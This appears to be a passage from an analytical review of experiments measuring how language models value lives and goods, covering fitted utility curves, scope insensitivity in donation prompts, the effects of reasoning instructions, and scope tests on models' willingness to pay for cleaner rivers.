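For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in 92 per cent of pairs not used in the fitting. Utilities fitted to random answers did so in 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the model's preferences have a consistent order, but weaker evidence of how far apart the options are in utility, because the score counts only whether the preferred option was predicted.

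Finally, for each good, Mazeika and colleagues plotted the fitted means against the quantities and drew the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b are constants for that good. Going from 1 life to 10 adds a ln 10 to the utility. Going from 100 to 1,000 also adds a ln 10, because ln 1,000 − ln 100 = ln 10. So if the curve measures value, saving 900 additional people adds exactly as much as saving nine additional people did, and each of the 900 counts for a hundredth of what each of the nine counted for. This is strong psychophysical numbing, although the value never stops rising.

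### How well the curve fitted

Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithm often fits very well. Their plotted example shows how GPT-4o values the wellbeing of 13 individuals or types of individual, including Beyoncé, Vladimir Putin and a middle-class American. They measure wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. The points lie close to the fitted curves, but the quantity is years for one person, not a number of lives. Diminishing value is easier to defend for years, since a tenth extra year may matter less to someone than the first.

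The researchers excluded any good for which the average squared distance between the points and the curve exceeded 0.05. Not calculating exchange rates for these goods is reasonable, because rates based on a badly fitting curve would be meaningless, but the rule also removes the strongest evidence against a logarithmic curve. If the utilities of amounts 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 rise in a straight line with the amount, from −2 to 2, the best logarithmic curve through them has an average squared error of nearly 0.6, more than ten times the limit. The rule would probably have excluded a good that a model valued linearly, so the remaining fits can't show that models value all goods logarithmically.

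The logarithm also has no value at zero lives, since ln N falls without limit as N approaches zero. Without a utility for saving nobody, we can't say how many times better it is to save 1,000 people than to save one. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the choices unchanged but changes these ratios. The constant a is therefore not a scope elasticity, and the researcher can't convert it into one without first deciding which outcome has zero utility.

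Taken literally, a logarithmic valuer would also refuse any gamble that might save nobody. It would choose saving one person for certain over a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million. No one is likely to believe that of a model, so the curve can at most describe the range of quantities the researchers tested. An experimenter could include "nobody is saved" as an outcome, or use ln(1 + N), which equals zero at N = 0, but the prompt would still need to state the starting point. In the final version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they leave each model to assume its own baseline state of the world.

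### Value or noise

Even a curve that fits closely may not measure value, because the distances between the fitted utilities come from how consistently a model chooses, and consistency depends on noise as well as value.

Suppose a model values lives linearly, but its sense of each total is off by a random percentage every time it answers. It perceives N lives as N × e^ε, where ε is a random error with standard deviation s. It then picks N₁ lives over N₂ whenever

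N₁ × e^ε₁ > N₂ × e^ε₂

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln N₁ + ε₁ > ln N₂ + ε₂

which is the rule that a logarithmic valuer with errors of constant size would follow. The two make identical choices with identical frequencies. With s = 0.5, each picks two lives over one 84 per cent of the time, and 200 lives over 100 also 84 per cent of the time. A researcher who assumes constant noise will find a logarithm, though the model in this case values every life equally.

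Thurstone's model lets the variance differ between outcomes, so it could in principle attribute the pattern to noise that grows with the number, but in practice the data can hardly separate this explanation from a logarithmic one. Suppose the mean value is linear in N and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation proportional to N. If the noise is set so that doubling the number gives 84 per cent, as it does for the logarithmic valuer, then tripling it gives 92 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the logarithmic valuer. With this amount of noise, the two predictions never differ by more than about three percentage points, while a single answer out of 20 changes the measured result by five. A close fit to a logarithm therefore doesn't separate the two explanations, though combining many pairs might.

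If a model always picks the larger amount of a good, the frequencies of those choices can't be used to measure how much more it values that amount. The fitted distance between the utilities of 10 lives and 100 lives then depends mostly on the other outcomes in the list, and on how many of them rank between the two. If an experimenter uses quantities that rise by equal ratios, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, for several goods at once, those quantities may be spaced roughly evenly in the ranking. Evenly spaced utilities for such quantities lie on a logarithmic curve, so the choice of quantities could produce some of the logarithmic shape.

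Gambles could resolve this, since choices between them depend on the distances between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices, then compared it with the average utility of the gamble's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the gap and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the fitted utilities were only a ranking, there would be no reason for the gambles' utilities to match these averages. The result supports treating the distances as meaningful to some degree.

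It doesn't settle the question for lives. Its example gamble is a half chance of $100 and a half chance of nothing, and a result averaged over varied outcomes can be good even if the curve for lives is wrong. A direct test would offer 100 lives for certain against equal chances of 10 and 1,000. If value is logarithmic, the two options are equal, because ln 100 is halfway between ln 10 and ln 1,000. A linear valuer would greatly prefer the gamble, which saves 505 people on average. Neither option includes an outcome of zero, where the logarithm is undefined. Caution about risk could still produce the logarithmic answer, so the experimenter would also need to run the version with deaths.

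Noise also affects the comparison of reasoned with direct answers. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that, in a common model of choice, multiplying every utility by a constant changes choices in the same way as multiplying the chooser's sensitivity to utility by that constant. Suppose the constant a in a model's curve doubles after the model reasons. The step from 1 life to 10 is now twice as large, but so is the step from 100 to 1,000, and the curve is no closer to a straight line. Reasoning may only have made the model more consistent. The paper's remedy is to fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1 before estimating sensitivity.

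A fitted curve also may not apply far beyond the questions that produced it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context in which developers deploy it, so the paper fits utilities separately for each context, using every pair from a list of 50 outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to outcomes such as rescuing 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people, then promises a model those outcomes if it succeeds at a task. It reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the model's behaviour. Neither finding establishes the shape of the curve, but both are reasons not to treat one set of answers as the model's settled valuation.

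### When twice as many should count twice as much

A low elasticity is a mistake only if the question warrants a higher one. The table gives a defensible answer to each kind of question for a respondent who thinks every life counts equally.

| Question | Defensible answer |
|---|---|
| How much of a fixed sum would you give? | Whatever does the most good per dollar; it need not rise with the number in need |
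| What is the most your household would pay? | More for more lives, but less than in proportion once the sums strain the budget |
| What is the most a government should spend on this project? | In proportion to the lives saved, while the budget allows |
| How good would it feel? | No particular pattern |
| Which of these outcomes is better? | The one with more lives saved, which any exponent above zero also gives |
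| How many times better is one outcome than the other? | In proportion to the lives saved |
| Would you take a certain rescue or a gamble? | The higher expected number, unless there is a reason for caution |

A household's budget matters less over a narrow range of quantities, because almost anyone who would pay 10 cents to save one bird could afford 20 cents to save two.

A model that refuses to kill one person to save five, or five hundred, may be following a rule against killing. If so, its refusals don't show how it values the five hundred. Mazeika and colleagues note that a utility function can represent such a rule only with infinite values. They also stress that they use "utility" in its technical sense, not in the sense used in utilitarian ethics. A model can have perfectly consistent preferences without counting each life equally, since linear valuation is a further moral claim.

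The wording of the question can also weaken the case for expecting a proportional answer. Mazeika and colleagues ask which state of the world a model would prefer, given an observation about it. An observation that 1,000 people have recovered from a terminal illness also implies that at least 1,000 people were ill, and a reader may take that into account. Critics have raised this problem in the dispute over the exchange rates between nationalities. If a question names a fixed group of people and states what happens to all of them under each option, there is less room for such inferences and more reason to expect value to rise in proportion to the number saved.

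## What happens when models reason before giving to one victim or to millions?

The Rokia and food-crisis letters work as language model prompts with almost no changes. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, adapted them from Small and colleagues and ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine developers, collecting 51,955 usable answers. One experiment varied how the models reasoned and two varied the number of victims, but none varied both independently.

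In the basic set-up, which uses hypothetical money, a model reads that it has just earned $5 for completing a survey and may donate any of it to Save the Children. It then reads either a description of one hungry child (Rokia or one of four similar children) or statistics about roughly 21 million people in four African countries. The model chooses a whole-dollar donation from $0 to $5 and rates how upset, sympathetic and touched it is.

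In nine of the ten experiments, the models were also told to act as participants in an economics study and to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that follows this instruction well should give what it expects a person to give, so if it neglects the number of victims, it may be accurately imitating human scope insensitivity. Only the first experiment also included prompts that gave the model no role or the role of an adviser.

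In that experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the single child and $3.79 in response to the statistics. The difference is a Cohen's d of 0.22, about twice the average that Lee and Feeley found in people. An appendix splits the same 3,726 answers by temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. The effect is 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at temperature 0.7. Three-quarters of the answers come from the higher setting, so an average weighted by answers would be about 0.13. Raiyan gives every model equal weight when pooling, which may explain part of the gap between 0.13 and 0.22.

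### Four instructions about reasoning

In the experiment on reasoning, Raiyan paired each letter with four versions of the prompt. The baseline had no instruction to reason. The step-by-step version asked the model to think about the situation, the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. The empathetic version asked it to think about how the victims feel and what they endure every day. The utilitarian version asked about lives saved per dollar, the benefit of an additional dollar, cost-effectiveness and how to maximize total welfare.

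| Instruction | Gift to one child | Gift to millions | Cohen's d | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 | −0.003 |
| Step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 | −0.008 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 | −0.005 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 | 0.001 |

A positive d means the single child received more. The elasticities are calculated from the average gifts, with the letters treated as a comparison between one person and 21 million.

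Instructing the models to reason step by step nearly tripled the effect size. The gap widened because their average gift to the single child rose by 26 cents, while their gift to the millions rose by one cent. In people, the arithmetic exercise had narrowed the gap by lowering the gift to the child.

Only the utilitarian instruction closed the gap between donations to one child and donations to millions. With it, the model gave $3.15 for one child and $3.23 for 21 million people, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model no longer favoured the child, but it did not multiply the value of helping one person by the number of people either. The elasticity of its donations with respect to the number of victims was as close to zero as before.

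The comparison with the empathetic instruction is also evidence against multiplication. After thinking about the victims' suffering, models gave the millions $3.22, one cent less than after thinking about lives per dollar. Both instructions raised the gift to the millions by about 40 cents, but the gift to the child rose by 51 cents with the empathetic instruction and by 15 cents with the utilitarian one. If reasoning about lives per dollar had made the models respond to the size of the group, it should have raised the gift to the millions more than the empathetic instruction did.

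The step-by-step instruction mentioned the number of people and the effective use of money, so it was not a neutral request to think. Its content resembles that of the utilitarian instruction, yet the two moved the gap in opposite directions. Models may have taken "how many people could be helped" as a question about what their own few dollars could do. That question has a clearer answer for Rokia, since her letter promises that the money will go to her. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a request for reasoning that left the subject open.

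It is also unclear how much reasoning the models wrote before choosing. The instruction asked them to think before answering, but the prompt ended by requiring an exact format, with the donation on the first line and a brief explanation on the last. A model that followed this format strictly and had no separate space for thinking would have chosen the amount first and explained it afterwards. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, reasoning written after the answer did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning. The differences between the four rows may therefore reflect the prompts' different contents more than whether the models reasoned before answering.

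The baseline row, which has no instruction, probably mixes direct answers with answers that followed unseen reasoning. One of the 16 models in the donation experiments was R1, DeepSeek's reasoning-trained model. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) asked R1 to answer without thinking, and it still used an average of 1,188 reasoning tokens (word fragments).

The average gap without any reasoning instruction also varied across experiments. It was 17 cents in this experiment, 16 cents in the joint evaluation experiment, and 36 cents among models that had no lesson in the teaching experiment. The prompts were nearly the same, although the teaching experiment added a question about the identifiable victim effect at the end. The step-by-step gap of 42 cents looks like a small increase compared with 36 cents.

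Changing the story mattered far more. In an experiment on cultural distance, Raiyan replaced the letters with descriptions of a sick child or of regional health statistics, and gifts averaged about $1.08 more for the child. She received $4.08 if she lived in the United States and $3.80 if she lived in Mali, while gifts for the statistics ranged from $2.80 to $2.88. None of these prompts included an instruction to reason.

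The step-by-step instruction affected individual models very differently. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, came to favour the millions strongly, with a d of −1.10. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B showed no difference between the letters. Meta's LLaMA 3 70B Instruct had a d of 6.37, but it gave almost exactly $5 to the child every time. With so little variation, even a moderate difference in dollars produces a huge effect size, so the average gifts are easier to interpret than d in such cases.

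### From one victim to three million

The experiment on the number of victims used counts of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 3,000,000 children facing hunger in Mali, with no instruction to reason. Across 2,492 answers, the average gift fell 28 per cent, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, which is a scope elasticity of −0.02.

Raiyan calls the result psychophysical numbing, but it is closer to compassion fade because the total gift fell. The decline followed the logarithm of the number of children more closely than the number itself, though the logarithm still explained only 6 per cent of the variation in gifts (R² = 0.06). Differences between models and other features of the prompts accounted for most of the rest.

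The number of victims also affected the models differently. It explained 33 per cent of the variation in gifts for LLaMA 3 70B, but none for Granite or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Granite and Qwen3-235B may have shown no effect for different reasons, because Granite gave close to the maximum in the first experiment and Qwen3-235B did not.

Part of the average fall in gifts may come from how the victims were described. The example prompt for one victim is about "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the larger groups are anonymous, so going from 1 child to 10 also removed a name and an age. Half the prompts put the number in context, for instance by comparing 100,000 children with the crowd in a large football stadium. The context raised gifts somewhat for the two largest groups but did not remove the decline.

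A further experiment controlled better for how much the prompt identified the victims, comparing one child with a group of eight at four levels of detail. The prompts concerned medical treatment and again included no instruction to reason. With no personal details, the single child received an average of $3.33 and the group $3.13. When every child had a name, an age and a short life story, the averages were $3.598 and $3.594, so each child in the group received about an eighth as much as a child presented alone.

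Describing the victims raised gifts to the group by 46 cents and gifts to the single child by 26 cents. Kogut and Ritov had found that, in people, identifying victims raises gifts most when there is only one. The models responded to personal stories, but not to whether there were one or eight.

Details without a full story had a less consistent effect. In an experiment that varied only the description of a single victim, adding the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents. The average then fell as the prompt added the child's gender, name and home, reaching a low of $3.27. A full story raised it again to $3.62.

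Raiyan also tested whether the feelings that models reported explain the effect of description. Reported distress statistically accounted for 27 per cent of the effect and reported empathy for 6 per cent. But the required format made the models state the donation before rating their feelings, so the ratings could be a justification of the donation and can't show that distress caused it.

### What a five-dollar limit can hide

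A donor who values each child equally and gives $1 for one child would give $8 for eight. Because the scale allows only whole dollars up to $5, a model that gives $1 for one child can have an elasticity of at most ln 5 / ln 8 ≈ 0.77. The maximum is lower for a model that gives more for one child. The table gives the highest elasticity the scale allows, based on the average gift to one child.

| Numbers compared | Gift to one child | Measured elasticity | Highest possible elasticity |
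|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8, no details | $3.33 | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 8, full stories | $3.60 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 3,000,000 | $3.29 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

For three million children, an elasticity above 0.03 could not be observed from that starting point. Even if a reasoning instruction had led a model to value the children in full proportion to their number, the model could have given only $5, which a model that valued three million children only slightly more than one might also have given.

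The $5 maximum doesn't explain why gifts fell, but it does explain some of the flat results. On average, the models gave one child $1.71 less than the maximum, so they could have given more to the larger groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, however, gave $5 for both letters on every trial in the first experiment. An elasticity of zero can't show how such a model values larger groups, because its valuation could be linear, logarithmic or completely insensitive to number and it could still give the maximum. Excluding these two models raised the overall d in that experiment from 0.22 to 0.27.

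We can also infer less from the gifts because none of the prompts specified how many children $5 would help. A donor who counts all lives equally may have no reason to give more when three million are hungry, and might even think that $5 will visibly change one child's life but make no noticeable difference in a national famine. Small and colleagues note that people respond more to the proportion of a group in danger than to the absolute number, and $5 is a far larger proportion of what one child needs. So a smaller gift to millions than to one child suggests that a model is not adding up lives, but it does not measure the value the model places on those lives.

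Models can show nearly linear valuation on a limited scale when they see the whole range of quantities before they answer. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated how sums of money would feel on a scale from −50 to 50. Two of the models also rated all the sums together in one prompt, and their exponents rose from about 0.16 to 0.20 when each sum appeared alone to between 0.87 and 0.98. When the models answered one question at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the exponents were about 0.34 to 0.56.

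That experiment varied the amount of money and how it was presented, but it did not vary reasoning or involve lives. Its design could still be used with small groups of victims. A model could rate the value of saving 1, 2, 4 and 8 children from 0 to 100, with all four options visible, and an eightfold difference would fit easily on that scale. It could give these ratings with and without reasoning to test whether the exponent changes. A three-millionfold difference would not fit on any such scale, so testing larger numbers would still require gambles or trades against other goods.

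### Arithmetic, lessons and side-by-side choices

Some of the other experiments tried to make models more analytical without asking them to reason about the donation. In one, models first either solved five arithmetic problems or gave one-word feelings about things like home and a newborn kitten. They gave the single child an average of $2.84 after arithmetic and $3.35 after the feeling exercise. Gifts to the millions were only slightly higher after the feeling exercise than after arithmetic (d = 0.09). After arithmetic, models gave hardly any more to the child than to the millions.

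The same two exercises had produced a similar difference in people, probably because arithmetic lowered their gifts to Rokia. In the models, the feeling exercise seems to have raised the gift, while arithmetic changed it little. Models with no exercise gave the child $2.94 and $3.00 in two of the other experiments, closer to the arithmetic group's $2.84. Both the human and model conclusions rely on comparisons across experiments, because neither the human experiment nor the model version included a group that did no exercise.

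Teaching models about the identifiable victim effect widened the gap between the average gifts to one child and to millions from 36 to 54 cents. The gift to the millions fell by 18 cents, while the gift to the child did not change. Raiyan presents this as a close replication of the human result, but in people the lesson had lowered the gift to the child instead. A summary table in the study also lists the effect as falling from 0.35 to 0.19 after the lesson, which contradicts the average gifts. The table may have confused two measures, since 0.19 matches the size of the fall in gifts to the millions.

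The lesson failed even though, according to Raiyan, 94.5 per cent of answers identified and defined the bias correctly. Raiyan reports this figure as a share of models, but no count out of 16 comes to 94.5 per cent, so it must be a share of answers. The test was easy because the question named the identifiable victim effect, then asked whether the model was aware of it and whether this awareness had influenced the donation. A model could recognize the name without having used the idea when choosing an amount. GPT-OSS-20B was the only exception to the general pattern. After the lesson, it gave the child less (d = −0.59) without giving the millions less.

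In a related experiment, one prompt described favouring identifiable victims as irrational and urged the model to be consistent and to give where money does the most good. Overall gifts rose, but the child still received more than the millions (d = 0.27). Two milder prompts, which only described how people react to individuals and statistics, produced similar gaps (d = 0.35 and 0.30), and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The general appeal to rationality therefore reduced this gap much less than the utilitarian instruction, which told the model what to think about, although both asked for the money to do as much good as possible.

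The joint evaluation experiment put Rokia and the millions in the same prompt. When models saw only one of the two, they gave $2.94 to Rokia or $2.78 to the statistical victims. When they saw both, they could divide the $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the wider crisis and themselves. Rokia received $2.47 on average, the fund received $1.28, and the models kept $1.31.

Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation halves the identifiable victim effect, from a d of 0.14 to 0.07. But the 0.07 comes from comparing Rokia's gift when she appeared alone with a gift of $2.85 in the joint condition, rather than from comparing her with the millions. In the direct division, she received almost twice as much as the fund, a larger advantage than in separate evaluation. The amounts are also inconsistent. The $2.85 is supposed to be Rokia's share in the joint condition, but the breakdown puts her share at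 $2.47. The three average shares add up to $5.06, and rounding to the nearest cent can't account for the extra six cents.

Seeing both options did not lead the models to favour the larger group. A model that valued lives in proportion to their number would give everything to whichever option saves more lives per dollar, which the prompt did not specify. Splitting the $5 between a child and a fund is hard to justify as an attempt to save the most lives, since either could use more than that amount.

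### Do reasoning-trained models favour the many?

Raiyan argues that reasoning-specialized models reverse the identifiable victim effect. The clearest case is DeepSeek's V3 and R1. V3, an instruction-following model, gave $4.32 to the single child and $3.61 to the millions (d = 0.75). R1, a reasoning model, gave $2.80 to the child and $3.10 to the millions (d = −0.43). The scope elasticity is about −0.01 for V3 and 0.01 for R1.

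R1 gave less than V3 in both cases, by $1.52 to the child and 51 cents to the millions. The reversal therefore came from a general reduction that was larger for the child. This resembles the effect of arithmetic on human donors. It also fits *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, which compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six economic games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less. Those games did not vary the number of people in need, so they are relevant only to R1's lower generosity.

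Differences between R1 and V3 can't be attributed to reasoning training alone, because the models may also differ in other parts of their training. R1 also doesn't appear to be less biased than V3 in general. Kraishan compared the two models on six other biases, including anchoring (leaning towards a number one has just read) and the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average bias was 0.275 for R1 and 0.249 for V3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pairs of models from three other developers gave similar results. Kraishan's experiments varied reasoning but not the quantity of any good, and they don't show how R1 values lives.

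Results from other models contradict the claim. OpenAI trained both of its GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, and GPT-OSS-120B had one of the largest effects in favour of the single child (d = 1.55), while GPT-OSS-20B had a small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.19). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also reasons before answering, favoured the child too (d = 1.00). Raiyan places GPT-OSS-120B among the heavily instruction-tuned models and attributes its preference for the child to that training. However, most reasoning-trained models also receive instruction training, so the two groups overlap.

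| Model | Gift to one child | Gift to millions | d, all answers | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
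| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT 5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The study does not report which thinking settings the models used. Users can turn reasoning on, off or up in some models, so we can't tell whether those models' answers followed long reasoning or none. These models include GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the three that Raiyan cites as evidence of a reversal.

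Temperature changed the direction of the effect in two of these models. GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured the millions at temperature 0 and strongly favoured the child at 0.7, while GPT 5.2 did the opposite. R1 gave equal amounts at temperature 0, so its reversal appears only at the higher setting. Temperature affects how a model samples its words but not its weights or training, so training alone can't explain a preference that reverses with temperature.

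The results for single models are less reliable than the number of answers suggests. At temperature 0.7, most models answered 100 times in this comparison, 50 times for each kind of letter. Each kind had five versions, and nearly every average in the study's breakdown is a multiple of 20 cents, as would happen if a model gave the same whole-dollar answer each time it read a particular version. If so, repeating each letter ten times adds almost no information, and each model's result depends on only ten letters. Changing R1's answer from $3 to $5 on one of the five letters of a kind would be enough to produce its 40-cent gap at that temperature.

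## Do the prices models put on goods rise with the amount, and does reasoning change that?

The donation prompts didn't specify how many children $5 would help, so we can't infer much from the gifts about how models value each child. Asking for the price of a clearly described good avoids this problem. For example, a researcher can specify which rivers a tax would make cleaner and by how much, then compare the most a household would pay for a small improvement and for a large one.

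### What a scope test requires

Economists call this comparison a scope test. Some versions require willingness to pay to rise detectably with the amount, and the oil-pond survey failed by that standard. A more lenient version uses nested goods, where the larger good contains everything in the smaller one, and requires only that the price not fall. For example, cleaning both the local river and a distant one should be worth at least as much to a household as cleaning the local river alone. A scope elasticity of 0 passes this version, and even the Georgia shoppers would not clearly have failed it.

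Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied the lenient version to language models. They argue that scope tests suit models because some patterns of prices are wrong even when nobody knows the correct price, as with a cleaner river. They also asked the model to advise a household rather than answer as a member of the public with its own tastes. An adviser that puts a lower price on a plainly better policy is giving bad advice, even if a person who did the same when stating their own preferences might only be confused or tired.

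### Six models on a water tax

Alexander and Kling reused a survey of American households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers, which Vossler and colleagues had published in 2023. It rates water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. The nine scenarios combine three improvements with three areas:

- The improvement raises all water by one level, or raises everything below Level 3 up to Level 3, or raises everything below Level 2 up to Level 2.
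- The area is the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the full study region, which contains the home and is roughly 25 times larger than the local watershed.

Respondents vote yes or no on a policy at a stated tax, a common format in such surveys (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*). The six models voted at ten levels of tax, from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Each model answered every question ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes. The models could reason as they liked before voting, so the votes show how prices vary with quantity and income, but not whether they vary with reasoning.

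To turn votes into prices, Alexander and Kling took the lowest tax at which fewer than half of a model's votes were yes. As a second measure, they fitted a curve to the votes,

P(yes at tax t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − kt))

where c measures how attractive the policy is when it is free and k measures how strongly the tax puts the model off. The model is evenly split when c − kt = 0, so the estimated price is c/k.

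This only works if yes votes fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 answers about single watersheds at the $75,000 income, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was distant but approved almost any tax for their own household's watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, produced clear demand curves, with yes votes falling to 0 and 8 per cent at $3,000.

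Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes". Haiku always answered "Yes", which a bias towards agreeing or towards the last option could explain. A habit of picking the first option, which *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* found in several small models, can't explain it, because that habit would have produced "No" answers.

The scope tests gave these results:

| Test | What should happen | Result |
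|---|---|---|
| Nested improvements | Minimum Level 2 is worth at least as much as minimum Level 3 | One violation, by Haiku at the lowest income, within sampling noise |
| Distance | A distant watershed is worth less than the local one | Held in all 33 scored comparisons |
| Regional extent | The full region is worth at least as much as the local watershed | Sonnet 5 and Terra passed; Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight comparisons |

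The near-perfect record on nested improvements is limited evidence because many prices lay above the $3,000 maximum. A pair passes automatically when only the larger improvement's price is above that maximum. Alexander and Kling excluded pairs in which both prices exceeded it.

The models did worse on regional extent. At an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 priced the minimum Level 3 improvement at $1,620 for the local watershed but only $919 for the whole region, and this reversal was statistically significant. GPT-4o's reversals were not. Both models were willing to pay almost any tax for the home watershed, so they may have failed because they overvalued nearby improvements rather than because they ignored area.

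### How far passing is from multiplying

The passing models' fitted prices at a $75,000 income changed little with area. The table leaves out pairs in which either price is missing or above $3,000. The human figures are averages from the original survey, and the elasticities are calculated with the region at 25 times the size of the local watershed.

| Respondent | Improvement | Local watershed | Full region | Scope elasticity |
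|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One level | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Minimum Level 2 | $1,808 | $1,753 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Minimum Level 3 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | One level | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Minimum Level 3 | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | Minimum Level 3 | $2,945 | $2,657 | −0.03 |
| People | One level | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |
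| People | Minimum Level 2 | $492 | $463 | −0.02 |
| People | Minimum Level 3 | $217 | $207 | −0.01 |

For a one-level improvement, Sonnet 5's price rose by 27 per cent while the area grew 25-fold. The reported standard errors give a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.005 to 0.14 for the elasticity of price with respect to area. The top tax of $3,000 would have hidden an elasticity above about 0.3, but the estimate is well below that, so the cap does not explain the small price rise.

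Two of Sonnet 5's prices were slightly lower for the region, although it passed every scored comparison. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the scoring used a cruder measure, the lowest tax that lost the vote. There were only ten tax levels, so two slightly different prices can fall on the same level, and a tie counts as a pass.

People's prices responded no more to area than the models' did. Their prices for the region were slightly below those for their own watershed, a difference about the size of sampling error. The comparison is approximate because people's own watersheds varied in size. People also had more to look at than the models, which received the survey's text. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the researchers gave people six illustrated cards showing river quality and biodiversity, with icons for activities such as swimming and boating.

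People did respond to how much water quality would improve. They would pay more than twice as much for minimum Level 2 as for minimum Level 3 in their own watershed ($492 against $217), while Sonnet 5 would pay about one and a half times as much. The levels are ranks with no measured distance between them, so these ratios can't be converted into elasticities. Still, a respondent can neglect the size of an area while attending closely to the quality of its water.

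Proportional pricing would be an odd standard for this tax. If Sonnet 5's price had risen in proportion to area, its recommended payment for a family earning $75,000 would have been nearly $29,000 a year. A family can visit only a limited number of rivers, and households elsewhere in the region have reasons to pay for the water near them. But restoration can be worth more when it is complete, because fish and other wildlife move between stretches of river. A reasonable price could therefore rise quickly or slowly with area, so an elasticity of 0.07 is not in itself an error.

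The prices for distant water are harder to defend. Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement in a single distant watershed at $462, but added only $308 when the improvement was extended from the local watershed to the full region, which adds about 24 times the local area. Terra valued one distant watershed at $925 and all the additional area at $443. The difference could be chance for Sonnet 5, but for Terra it is about twice its standard error. A family with one clean river nearby may value a second less, but this effect would have to be very strong for so much extra water to add less than the value of one distant watershed alone.

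Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by following a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. The newest models' prices fit such a rule fairly well. With a fixed share, a 1 per cent rise in income would raise prices by exactly 1 per cent. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, it raised the models' prices by 1.0 to 2.2 per cent, while in surveys of people the rise is usually well under 1 per cent. A fixed share of income would also give the same price for one river as for a hundred.

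At the $75,000 income, Sonnet 5's prices average about four times what people would pay, and Terra's about six times.

### Reasoning can raise a price or lower it

Before the votes, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models directly for the highest tax a household with an income of $100,000 should accept. In some versions of the question the model gave only a dollar amount, and in others it could reason first. Reasoning multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

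The open-ended answers also differed greatly from the votes. Haiku's median stated maximum was between $575 and $1,650 a year, depending on the scenario, yet at a lower income it voted for a $3,000 tax every time. Newer models show a similar inconsistency. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. An elasticity estimated from prices therefore may not match one estimated from the same model's choices.

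Reasoning lowered the prices models put on everyday nuisances in *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told six models that they were assistants who make all of a user's decisions. Each prompt offered the user money for waiting longer for an appointment, walking to a more distant one, going hungry until a late food delivery, or accepting a painful electric shock. The models answered each offer five times, using only "Yes" or "No". The researchers held the amount of discomfort fixed, varied the reward from €0.10 to €1,000, and estimated the sum at which the model accepted half the time. That sum is the least the user must receive, rather than the most the user would pay.

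For a 60-minute wait, they also tried a prompt that asked for reasoning before the final answer but, unlike the step-by-step prompt in the donation experiments, did not suggest what to reason about.

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | under €0.10 | more than −50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | −4% |
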